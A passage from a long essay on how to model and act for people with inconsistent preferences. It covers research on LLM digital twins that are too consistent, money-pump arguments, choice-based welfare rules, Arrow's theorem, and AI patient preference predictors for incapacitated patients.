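Schwitzgebel and Cushman found order effects again in a second experiment, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015). This time they made some people wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case, but this didn't reduce the effect. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or had held a stable opinion before the experiment. Horvath and Wiegmann (2022), in *Intuitive Expertise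 in Moral Judgments*, tested ethicists for five kinds of bias. The ethicists showed some of the biases, but in some cases they did a little better than other people.

None of these experiments followed people through months of reflection. The philosophers' answers might have drifted back to their usual views within a week, in which case the order of the questions would have changed their answers only temporarily. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to encounter the same arguments in different orders over a long period, then compare their settled views. If the groups ended up with different views, an endorsed model of Joan would need to include each set of views she might reach and what would lead her to it, even though each set could be perfectly consistent on its own.

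## Whether models of individuals are too consistent

Researchers can check a model of what Joan will say next week, though nobody can yet check a model of what she would think after years of reflection. They have started doing such checks on a large scale with digital twins. If twins are less accurate because they are more consistent than the people they represent, that would support the argument that a faithful model has to copy a person's inconsistencies.

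### How researchers build and score a twin

To build a digital twin, researchers interview someone at length or give them a long questionnaire. They put the record into a language model's prompt (the text it responds to) and tell it to answer new questions as that person would. The person answers the same questions, and the researchers compare the two sets of answers.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used an AI interviewer to question 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. According to the team's policy brief, *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), their original AI simulations of these people predicted their answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

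*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is a public dataset for building twins. It contains 2,058 Americans' answers to 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic preferences, among other things. The researchers held back 88 questions that tested people for well-known biases and asked whether they would buy various products. They built the twins from the rest. The same people answered the 88 questions again a few weeks after the first time.

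A yes-or-no answer scores 1 if it matches the person's and 0 if it doesn't. An answer on a scale loses points in proportion to its distance from the person's, so a 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83 if the person said 5. The twins mentioned earlier averaged 71.7% on this measure, about 88% of what people's own second answers scored.

The 88% is less impressive than it sounds, because random answers, which scored 59.2%, would be 72% as accurate as the person by the same method. The twins covered a little over half of the distance between random answers and people's own second answers (12.5 of 22.5 points).

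A twin can also predict a person's first answers better than the person's second answers do. Suppose every question is yes-or-no and people give their usual answer 90% of the time. Their second answers will match their first 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, about the rate in this study. A twin that always gives their usual answer will match their first answers 90% of the time, but one that copies their inconsistency, by giving the other answer at random one time in ten, will match only 82% of the time. So if someone's inconsistency is random, leaving it out makes a twin more accurate.

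### The Columbia mega-study

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave digital twins a harder test. They ran 19 new studies with 1,784 people from the Twin-2K-500 dataset, measuring 164 outcomes on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and misinformation. They compared the twins with versions of the same language model that were given less information about each person.

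| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving a twin over 500 of a person's answers improved accuracy by only 0.014 compared with giving it no information about the person, and the difference between the top two rows could be due to chance. The correlations improved more, because they measure whether people who give higher answers than others have twins that do the same. Peng and colleagues imagine two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, and fuller twins might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is wrong by one point, but the fuller twins put the two people in the right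 order.

A model can be fairly accurate without any information about a person, because people often agree. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026), Americans chose which of two life stories they would prefer for themselves, and GPT-5.4's choices predicted a person's choice better than another person's choices did. If 70% of people prefer one life, a model that always picks it will match 70% of them, while a randomly chosen person will match another only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time.

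The low correlations in the mega-study aren't entirely due to the language model. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical program on the same records, plus up to 650 other people's answers to the question it had to predict. Its average correlation stayed below 0.29. Even 500 of a person's answers seem to provide only a little information about how they will respond to something new.

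Park and colleagues have since reported better results with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Twins given both an interview and a survey matched 72.8% of people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Always giving the most common answer would have matched 59.3%, and people matched their own answers 79.5% of the time. These questions were probably easier to predict than those in the mega-study. The interviews contained the answers to about one in ten of the General Social Survey questions and gave some basis for inferring about four in ten more. In economic games played for real money, the same twins predicted people's choices no better than guessing that everyone would make the average choice.

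### Less varied and more rational than people

In the mega-study, twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The average twin's answer was 25.2% of the scale away from its person's answer, but only 17.5% away from the generic answer, which the model gave without information about any person. Twins built with more information about each person can be closer to that person than to the generic answer. Park and colleagues' most detailed twins agreed with their person 73% of the time and with the generic answer 64% of the time, whereas twins built only from demographic facts agreed with their person 61% of the time and with the generic answer 75%.

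The twins were also too rational. In a version of Allais's puzzle, all of Toubia and colleagues' twins took the safer gamble whichever of the two choices they faced, which fits the independence axiom. People were much more divided, and as a group their choices broke the axiom. In another task, the twins always used the strategy most likely to win, which only about 30% of people did. About 45% of people refused a vaccine with a 5% risk of death that would protect them from a flu with a 10% risk of death, but only 4% of twins did.

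Peng and colleagues found the same tendency in new experiments. Adding a clearly inferior option to a menu often makes a similar but better option more popular, and adding an extreme option often does the same for the middle one. The twins showed neither effect. They tended to stick with a default option in a famous published experiment, but not in a new one, so they may have been repeating a result from their training data rather than predicting what the person they modeled would choose.

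Most of this evidence is about groups. In the Allais experiment, for instance, each person faced only one of the two choices, so nobody could give inconsistent answers. The twins failed to reproduce an overall pattern, but that doesn't show which people would have contradicted themselves.

### Opinions that fit together too well

Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, gave 28 language models personas, which are short demographic descriptions of people, and compared the models' answers on 52 attitudes with the 2024 General Social Survey. They used two measures of constraint, Converse's term for how well one opinion predicts another.

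One measure is the share of the variation in all the answers that a single score, such as a left-right position, can account for. If the answers to two questions correlate at 0.2, the best single score accounts for (1 + 0.2)/2 = 60% of the variation. If they correlate at 0.6, it accounts for 80%. The other measure uses the determinant of the table of correlations, which reflects how much all the answers depend on one another. For two questions, the determinant is 1 minus the squared correlation, so it is 1 when the answers are uncorrelated and 0 when either answer determines the other.

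Barrie and Cerina found that the personas' opinions were substantially more constrained than people's. Demographic traits accounted for much more of the constraint in the personas than in people, and the personas lacked some of the secondary patterns in people's opinions. Park and colleagues' figures for Claude Opus 5.5 on the same survey show that the gap can be large and that a fuller record narrows it.

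| Measure | Twins with demographic facts | Twins with interviews and surveys | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average strength of correlation between two answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Variation that a single score accounts for | 43% | 24% | 14% |
| Average strength of correlation between an answer and political ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Spread of answers compared with people's | 70% | 87% | 100% |

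Newer models aren't necessarily better at avoiding excessive consistency. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) tested three models and found that their answers on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's. The highest figure came from GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the three, but it answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent.

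Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, avoided that problem by asking every question separately. They built 14,000 personas from real respondents to a European survey and gave them to two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. They estimated how many independent dimensions the answers to 15 questions had. This number would be 15 if the answers were all unrelated and 1 if they all moved together. It was 9.7 for people and just over 5 for each model.

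But people whose opinions have low constraint, like Converse's voters, don't necessarily contradict themselves. These studies show that language models get the structure of people's opinions wrong, but they don't show that the models leave out contradictions.

Personas can also be too changeable. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026), Proma, Druckman and colleagues repeated an experiment in which 341 people rated political statements, saw other people's ratings and could then revise their own. Twelve language models played each person, using demographic facts and personality scores. The models generally changed their ratings more than people did, and 11 of the 12 followed the group more closely. Their changes correlated only weakly with those of the people they played.

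Some of this apparent conformity may be due to chance, because the researchers used a setting that makes models' answers vary more. If a model's first rating is unusually low by chance, its next will probably be higher, which can look like moving towards the group. The personas also contained little information, and none of the models was among the strongest available in 2026.

### Where the extra consistency comes from

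Having little data about each person can make a model look too consistent even when it predicts as well as that data allows. Suppose party membership accounts for 20% of the variation in people's answers to each of two questions and pushes both answers in the same direction, while the remaining variation in one answer is unrelated to that in the other. People's answers to the two questions will correlate at 0.2. If a model is given only each person's party and predicts that party's average answer to each question, its predictions will correlate perfectly and have only 20% of the variance of people's actual answers. Yet no other prediction from party alone would have a smaller average squared error.

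Thin data isn't the whole explanation, because Suchecki and Florès found that Gemini and GPT-5-mini also greatly exaggerated how much the facts in a description matter. Their personas listed 31 facts about each person, including how important the person considered 21 values, and these facts predicted 19% of the variance in people's answers. If the models had given the average answer of people with the same description, the variance of their answers would have been 19% of people's. Instead, the variance that the descriptions produced was 62% of people's total variance for Gemini and 47% for GPT-5-mini.

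The models relied especially on facts about a person that resembled the question. For example, how important people considered caring for nature accounted for 62% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers about whether they felt responsible for reducing climate change, but 25% in their own answers. The country they lived in predicted their own answers better. If Joan said that caring for nature was very important to her, the model would be too likely to predict that she felt responsible for reducing climate change. This is a kind of stereotype about which opinions follow from which values, rather than about a social group.

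These exaggerated connections made the models less accurate. Their answers correlated with the matching person's at only 0.28 and 0.26. A statistical estimate of the average answer for each description correlated with people's answers at 0.44. However, this estimate had the advantage of using other people's answers to the same questions.

Park and colleagues trained an open model on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions, which raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%. The trained model also came closer than the Claude twins to the spread and correlations of people's answers. When the model had only demographic facts, training raised its accuracy to just 62.2%. So a fuller record of the person and training on how other people's opinions go together both reduce the excess consistency.

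Neither fuller records nor training the model made the twins less rational in the economic games. With fuller records, the Claude twins stayed as close as before to the choices that would earn the most money. The trained model instead became too generous and gave the same answer for nearly everyone. The twins may be too rational because of how developers train language models in general, but these experiments don't isolate the cause.

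### Why adding noise does not restore the person

Adding randomness to a twin's answers can correct excessive uniformity, but it also makes the twin resemble its person less. Suppose a twin's answers correlate at 0.4 with one another and at 0.3 with the real person's. Adding enough independent noise to double their variance will halve the first correlation to 0.2, which may be the right figure for people, but will also reduce the second to about 0.21.

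Bang and colleagues found something similar when they tried the usual remedies, such as more random settings, invented life stories and reminders that real people hold mixed views. On one open model, the remedies brought the correlations closer to people's, but the simulated people switched sides on an issue in 15% to 18% of cases when asked again, compared with 8% for real people over ten days. When they made the simulated people answer more steadily, the correlations became too strong again. On a second open model, most of the remedies left the answers steady but weakened the correlations much less.

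The researchers then gave each persona lasting quirks. One might be more conservative about climate change than most people who shared its general politics, and more liberal about banks. They gave more quirks to personas who rarely followed politics, in line with Converse's findings. When the personas were about as steady as people, this method matched the correlations in real surveys better than any of the remedies did, with both open models and on all three surveys.

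But Bang and colleagues assigned the quirks at random. A persona with Joan's age, job and party might be conservative about climate change every time, even if Joan isn't. The method can make a simulated population more realistic without making any persona more like the person it's based on.

Personas can also have the opposite problem, predicting individual choices fairly well but lacking the variety of real people. *The Persona Fidelity Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, compared personas with real Amazon customers. Personas with access to a customer's history ranked products with 72% to 85% accuracy. Yet by one measure, less than 10% of the real customers had a persona with similar tastes. Personas within a group were also more alike than the matching customers, with similarity scores of at least 0.94, compared with 0.56 to 0.68 for the customers, on a scale where 1 means identical tastes.

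### Testing whether a person's own contradictions matter

These results show that twins need more accurate information about each person, but that information might be perfectly consistent. They don't show that a twin would predict someone better if it copied her contradictions. To test that, researchers would have to compare twins that differ only in whether they copy the person's contradictions.

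Researchers would first need to find contradictions that last, such as Joan's conflicting beliefs about whether her father is safe living alone. They would check that she keeps acting on both beliefs, and that she isn't just reassuring her brother when she tells him their father is safe. They would then build five twins from the same interviews.

| Twin | What its record contains |
|---|---|
| Complete | Everything Joan said and did, including the contradiction |
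| Tidied | The same record with one side of the contradiction removed |
| Borrowed | The tidied record plus a contradiction from someone similar to Joan |
| Noisy | The tidied record, with enough randomness to make its answers vary as much as hers |
| Contextual | A consistent account of Joan, with a rule for how she answers in each setting |

Each twin would predict things that Joan hadn't yet been asked about, such as whether she would agree to her brother's plan to cancel their father's daily visitor, and whether she would cancel the visitor herself after leaving the house one night. The researchers should make two tidied twins, each keeping one side of the contradiction, because a single tidied twin might keep the less useful side. They should also have every twin give probabilities rather than single answers. Otherwise a twin that always gave Joan's most common answer could score higher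 than one that gave each answer exactly as often as she did.

If the complete twin did better than the tidied, borrowed and noisy ones across many people, that would show that people's particular contradictions help to predict them. If the contextual twin did just as well, a modeller could get the same benefit from a consistent account of how people's answers depend on the setting. The researchers would also have to check that the complete twin gave Joan's conflicting answers in the settings where she gives them. A language model that gave consistent answers despite the conflict in her record could fail the test even if the contradiction was useful.

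## How to act for a person whose values conflict

A twin that reproduced Joan's contradictions might predict her well and still be little help to someone who has to act for her. Suppose she has asked her brother to rent her a home while she is away. She picks a flat over a house when he asks about cost, but the house when he asks about space. A twin that predicts both answers is accurate, but he can rent only one of the two. According to an old argument, he should first make her preferences consistent, because anyone who acts on inconsistent preferences can lose money and get nothing in return.

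### Paying to end up where one started

*Money-Pump Arguments* describes a corrupt dean who has offered an academic a full professorship at $5,000 a year. The dean could also make her an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. She prefers full professor to associate, and associate to assistant, because an extra $500 doesn't make up for the lost prestige. But she prefers assistant professor to full professor, because it pays $1,000 more.

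She pays the dean $20 to swap the full professorship for the assistant one, $20 to swap that for the associate one, and $20 to swap that for the full professorship. She ends up with the job she started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the swaps. Philosophers call someone in her position a money pump. Joan could be exploited in the same way with only two options. A letting agent could talk about cost before one swap and about space before the next, and charge her for both.

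The usual reply is that the academic would foresee the later offers. If she doesn't know about them, the dean is just exploiting her ignorance, which could happen to anyone. If she does know, she can reason backwards from the last offer. She would pay to swap the associate professorship for the full one, so accepting the associate one would lead her back to her original job at a loss. She would rather stay an assistant professor, so she stops after the first swap, with a job she prefers to her original one.

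Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, found an order of offers that defeats this reply. The dean first offers to let her keep the full professorship for $20. If she refuses, he offers to swap it for the associate professorship, and if she refuses that too, for the assistant one. He stops as soon as she accepts an offer. She knows she would accept the last offer, so the middle one gives her a choice between the associate and assistant professorships, and she would take the associate one. The first offer is then a choice between the associate professorship and the full one minus $20. She prefers the full one, so she pays $20 to keep a job she already had. If a cent more never changes which job she prefers, a longer series of offers can cost her over a million dollars.

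She could still protect herself by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and sticking to it. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, accepts that nobody can exploit such a person, but argues that rationality doesn't require people to be so resolute. That objection matters less for Joan's brother, because he can follow a rule never to pay for something she already had. If he wanted to remove a circle from her preferences, the argument wouldn't give him a basis for choosing which preference to change.

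### Acting only on choices a person never reverses

Joan's brother could act only on those of her preferences that don't conflict. The method that left her cake and fruit unranked uses a rule from *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009), which ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. Suppose he has also asked Joan about a caravan.

| Homes on offer | Her choice when he asks about cost | Her choice when he asks about space |
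|---|---|---|
| Flat, house | Flat | House |
| Flat, caravan | Flat | Flat |
| House, caravan | House | House |
| Flat, house, caravan | Flat | House |

She never chooses the caravan when she could have the flat or the house, so the rule ranks both above it. She sometimes chooses the flat over the house and sometimes the house over the flat, so the rule doesn't rank those two. Her brother can exclude the caravan and sign the lease for either the flat or the house, since she hasn't consistently rejected either one for the other.

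The rule cannot rank options in a circle. Suppose it ranked x above y, y above z and z above x. Then Joan would never choose y when x was available, z when y was, or x when z was. If she could have any of the three, she would choose none of them. But she has to choose one, so at least one of the rankings must be wrong.

She prefers hiring a carer for her father to having him live with her, having him live with her to the care home, and the care home to the carer. Suppose she picks the carer when all three are possible. The rule still ranks the carer above having him live with her, and having him live with her above the care home. But she has now picked the carer when the care home was available and the care home when the carer was available, so the rule leaves those two unranked. The carer is therefore the only option with nothing ranked above it.

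Bernheim and Rangel also proved that any rule that ranks more pairs will sometimes imply that the person should have picked something else from the same options. So a modeller who wants a more complete ranking of Joan's options has to be willing to say that some of her choices were wrong.

Unfortunately, the rule may decide very little. If Joan picks the caravan by mistake 2% of the time when all three homes are on offer, there is a 64% chance that she will pick it at least once in 50 such choices. Once she has, the rule can't rank either of the other two homes above it. Bernheim and Rangel accept that choices might be "essentially useless as a normative guide" if a modeller counted those from every conceivable situation. They let the modeller leave out some choices, like those Joan made when a pillar hid the fruit, but want him to state his reasons. He then faces the same difficulty as anyone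 purifying preferences, though only for the choices he wants to leave out.

A modeller could also replace "never" with "less than 5% of the time". This would still rule out circles among 20 or fewer options, because a person who always chooses something can't choose every one of them less than 5% of the time. It would mean overruling Joan on the rare occasions when she picked the caravan, but she would probably be grateful.

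### Giving people options instead of ranking them

The economist Robert Sugden thinks Bernheim and Rangel's method has the same fault as other attempts to find an inner rational agent. *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma, 2020) describes Sugden's alternative, which is to rank only sets of options, not outcomes. On Sugden's view, a person is better off whenever she gains an option without losing any. If a landlord offers Joan the flat and the caravan and then adds the house, she is better off, whichever she takes and however often she changes her mind.

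Sugden's standard suits a council deciding what kinds of housing to allow, because residents will make their own choices later. It helps Joan's brother less. Neither a list with only the flat nor a list with only the house contains everything on the other, so the standard can't rank them. Once he has to sign, the closest he can come to following it is to look for a lease that she can end early.

More options may not always help, either. Bernheim and Rangel describe a shopper who picks strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, whatever it is, but buys nothing when there are thirty. She may have decided that she didn't want jam, or there may have been too many flavours to take in. By Sugden's standard, the larger selection is an improvement in both cases.

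Thoma argues that Sugden's criticisms don't require giving up on ranking outcomes. Sugden asks why a ranking should leave out context when people's choices depend on it. Thoma answers that Joan, like the flat-hunter with vague desires, may have no settled way of trading space for money, so neither of her choices has to be a mistake. Her desires make both the flat and the house better than the caravan but don't determine which of the two is better, so Bernheim and Rangel are right to leave that open.

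This is a good defence, and it doesn't rely on a hidden agent with consistent preferences. But it still allows others to correct a person's choices when those choices rest on false beliefs about how to get what the person wants. Thoma wonders whether an opponent of paternalism should accept even that. If we defer to people who are wrong about what is good for them, it isn't obvious why we should not defer to them when they are wrong about how to achieve their aims.

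### Letting the fragments vote

If one fragment of Joan cares about cost and another about space, her brother could treat them as voters. Bernheim and Rangel's rule already amounts to a unanimous vote. They proved that if a person has a consistent ranking in each condition, and could face any set of options in any condition, the rule ranks x above y exactly when all those rankings do, so it leaves many choices unsettled.

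A less demanding vote would settle more, but there is a limit to how well any such vote can work. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are at least three options, no method can turn every possible combination of voters' rankings into a single transitive ranking of all the options and also meet these conditions:

- If every voter prefers x to y, then x ranks above y.
- Whether x ranks above y depends only on how each voter ranks x against y.
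- No voter's preferences always prevail whatever the others think.

Majority voting meets all three conditions, but it can produce a circular ranking, as it did with Joan's daily rankings of cafés. Giving points for each place in the ranking avoids this but breaks the condition that only the voters' views of x and y should matter. Suppose the letting agent adds a second flat that is slightly smaller and more expensive than the first. An option gets two points for first place, one for second and none for third.

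| Home | Points from the cost fragment | Points from the space fragment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flat | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Second flat | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| House | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Without the second flat, the first flat and the house would have tied. Adding the second flat makes the first flat win, even though neither fragment's ranking of the first flat against the house has changed and nobody would take the second flat when the first was available. A voting method adopted to cope with Joan's context-dependence could therefore introduce new context-dependence.

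Arrow's theorem covers only methods that use rankings. If the space fragment's preference for the house were much stronger than the cost fragment's preference for the flat, Joan's brother could take that into account. But he would need a common scale to compare them, and Joan might rate their strength differently depending on which fragment was guiding her. He would also need to know how many fragments to count as voters. Psychologists can't yet count them, and splitting the cost fragment into one for rent and one for heating bills would give cost a majority.

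### Adding partial preferences together

Stuart Armstrong, who helped prove that behaviour alone can't reveal what people want, has set out a research agenda for combining a person's conflicting preferences into one utility function, mainly so that an AI could act on it. He would combine them by strength instead of by vote. He starts with what he calls partial preferences. Each compares situations that differ in one respect, such as two homes that differ only in price, and has a weight for how strongly the person holds it.

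Suppose Joan's preference for a cheaper flat has a weight of 3 and her preference for a roomier house has a weight of 2. The flat then scores higher by 1. But people also have meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. If Joan thinks she worries too much about money, and this meta-preference has a weight of 2, the weight on cost falls from 3 to 1 and the house scores higher.

*Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong's worked example, applies the method to an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes from a conveyor belt. The robot dislikes letting eggs move along the belt, but has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg on the floor. To compare them, the method by default gives the two groups the same average value. This gives an egg at the start of the belt a positive value, which Armstrong calls odd. The values disappear only because he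 also gave the robot a meta-preference that nothing but the sorting bins should matter.

Other choices in the method could matter just as much to Joan. In one variation, Armstrong subtracts from each weight the standard deviation of the person's answers to repeated questioning. If the standard deviation is 2 for Joan's weight on cost and 0.5 for her weight on space, the weights fall from 3 and 2 to 1 and 1.5. The house now wins even without her thought about worrying too much. Trusting steady answers more seems sensible, but so does not penalising cost just because Joan finds it hard to think about.

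Armstrong accepts that his method constructs a utility function rather than discovering one, and that some of its defaults are arbitrary. He hopes that any reasonable set of defaults will at least avoid disasters. That is plausible for Joan's housing, since the caravan would come last under any reasonable weights. But if her brother accepted only the conclusions that held under all reasonable weights, he would end up with roughly what he already knew from Bernheim and Rangel's rule.

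The weights may also fail to measure anything. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that utility functions neglect the possibility that some human values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale exists for comparing them. If space and money are incommensurable for Joan, the weights of 3 and 2 are products of the method rather than measurements of her values.

### Deciding for a patient who cannot speak

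Doctors and families face this problem when a patient loses the ability to make decisions. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* reports that most people leave no written instructions, and that the instructions people do leave often don't cover what happens. Most American states direct doctors to ask a surrogate, usually a close relative, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen.

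Relatives aren't very good at predicting which treatments a patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The patients said whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation in imaginary situations, and the surrogates, asked separately, guessed their answers correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than relatives the law would have appointed. A more recent review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median accuracy of 71%.

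Even these figures may overstate how well relatives predict patients' choices. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of imaginary strokes, surrogates predicted whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug with 96% accuracy. But 97.5% of the patients wanted it, so someone who knew nothing about them and always guessed yes would have done slightly better. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.18 for predictions about the drug and about zero for predictions about whether patients would join a medical trial.

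Discussing a patient's wishes beforehand may improve surrogates' predictions less than people expect, though the evidence is mixed. The review by Shalowitz and colleagues found no benefit. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites evidence that discussion mainly makes surrogates less likely to say they don't know. But the dementia review includes two studies from the 1990s in which surrogates predicted better if they had heard patients discuss their preferences or values.

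Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a simple rule based on what most Americans say they want. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would not want it otherwise. When a scenario gave no figures, the researchers went by whether it described the outlook in positive or negative terms. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases, which were probably easier than average. So surrogates' knowledge of the particular patient gave them no overall advantage.

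### When the patient's own wishes change

Nobody can predict a patient's wishes perfectly if the patient keeps changing them. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, a systematic review, explains that earlier reviews found stable wishes but relied on studies that asked people only twice within a short time. Studies that asked more often, over longer periods, found that goals and preferences change. One reason may be that healthy people assume they will want the same things when they are ill.

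Broad aims may be steadier. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* reports how frail older people, with a median age of 84, rated six aims over 24 weeks after an illness. Most consistently rated five of them as important, including comfort and independence, but only 32% to 43% said the same of living longer. Someone can hold all these aims steadily and still not know whether to accept a treatment that would extend life but reduce independence.

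Suppose Joan's father has a stroke, can no longer speak, and then develops pneumonia. Two years ago he signed a form refusing a ventilator. Last winter, when he was struggling for breath, he accepted one for three days. He has always refused to go to a specialist hospital 100 miles away if he could have a local ventilator or comfort care instead.

Joan should first ask whether he had changed his mind. If he said after last winter that he was glad to have had the ventilator, the form is out of date. But if he said afterwards that the form still stood and that he would probably do the same again, Bernheim and Rangel's rule excludes the distant hospital and doesn't rank the ventilator against comfort care. They discuss a similar conflict between what people choose in advance and what they choose when the time comes. Some would trust the earlier choice because the person was calm, and others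 the later one because the person then knew what was at stake. Bernheim and Rangel think choices alone can't settle this.

The alternatives don't settle it either. If Joan's father gets one vote as he was when he signed the form and one as he is now in the hospital, the result is a tie. Armstrong's method would give an answer, but it might depend on a default about how much to discount choices people make in extreme situations, and a default shouldn't decide whether he lives. Sugden's emphasis on keeping options open seems to favour the ventilator, since the doctors could remove it after a few days, whereas Joan's father might soon die without it. But he refused a ventilator on the form, so the doctors would have to override that refusal to keep his options open.

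His reasons could help more than any of these methods. If he signed the form because his own father had spent months on a ventilator with no hope of recovery, he may not have been thinking of three days for pneumonia. If he signed it because he never again wanted a tube down his throat, he was refusing even three days. Joan may know his reason, or be able to find it out from a letter or an old friend.

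### A personalised predictor

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014 that a computer could use surveys of similar people to predict what a patient would want. Critics objected that this wouldn't respect the patient as an individual. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues defend a personalised version called the P4. It would be a digital twin of the patient, made by training a language model on material such as interviews, health records and emails. They haven't yet finished or tested a prototype.

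Other researchers have tested a related system that uses different methods. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One version used only demographic facts, another used information that hospitals are likely to have, and a third added more about the person's preferences. The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three versions predicted better than the people's partners. Earp and colleagues point out that the developers included two of the P4's critics, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox.

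Starke and Jox worried that a language model might give the most common view in its training data instead of the patient's, much as the twins in the Columbia mega-study stayed close to the generic answer. Earp and colleagues reply that this is a technical problem that developers can reduce by changing how they train the model, and that only experiments will show how well that works. Experiments can test a P4 on healthy people's answers about imaginary illnesses, but not on the patients it is for, who can't confirm a prediction. Even a patient who recovers may want different things after the illness.

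Marchegiani (2026) raises a more basic objection in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. If a patient's messages contain good evidence of what he wanted, the family can read them, with more context than a prediction would preserve. If they don't, the P4 can only make a plausible guess based on what other people want. In an example from Earp and colleagues, a P4 supports its prediction by citing an email in which a man said he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, as a friend's father had been. On Marchegiani's view, the family could read that email themselves and wouldn't need the prediction.

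That seems right about a single clear email, though a family might never find it among 20,000 others, so a program that searched for such evidence could be very useful. Prediction is less useful when the evidence conflicts. If a P4 gave a 55% chance that her father would want the ventilator, Joan couldn't tell whether it had found little evidence or strong evidence on both sides. Earp and colleagues argue that it helps to know whether someone would want a treatment even if nobody knows why. But her father said yes once and no once, so without his reasons Joan can't tell which answer applies now.

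Relatives also may not want a computer to decide. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made such decisions for someone else. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor. The other five said they wouldn't use one, because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient, not on what the patient would have chosen. A common view was that surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made. If Joan took that view, a program could still show her the form, the hospital notes and anything her father had written about either, with the dates, and leave her to choose between the ventilator and comfort care.
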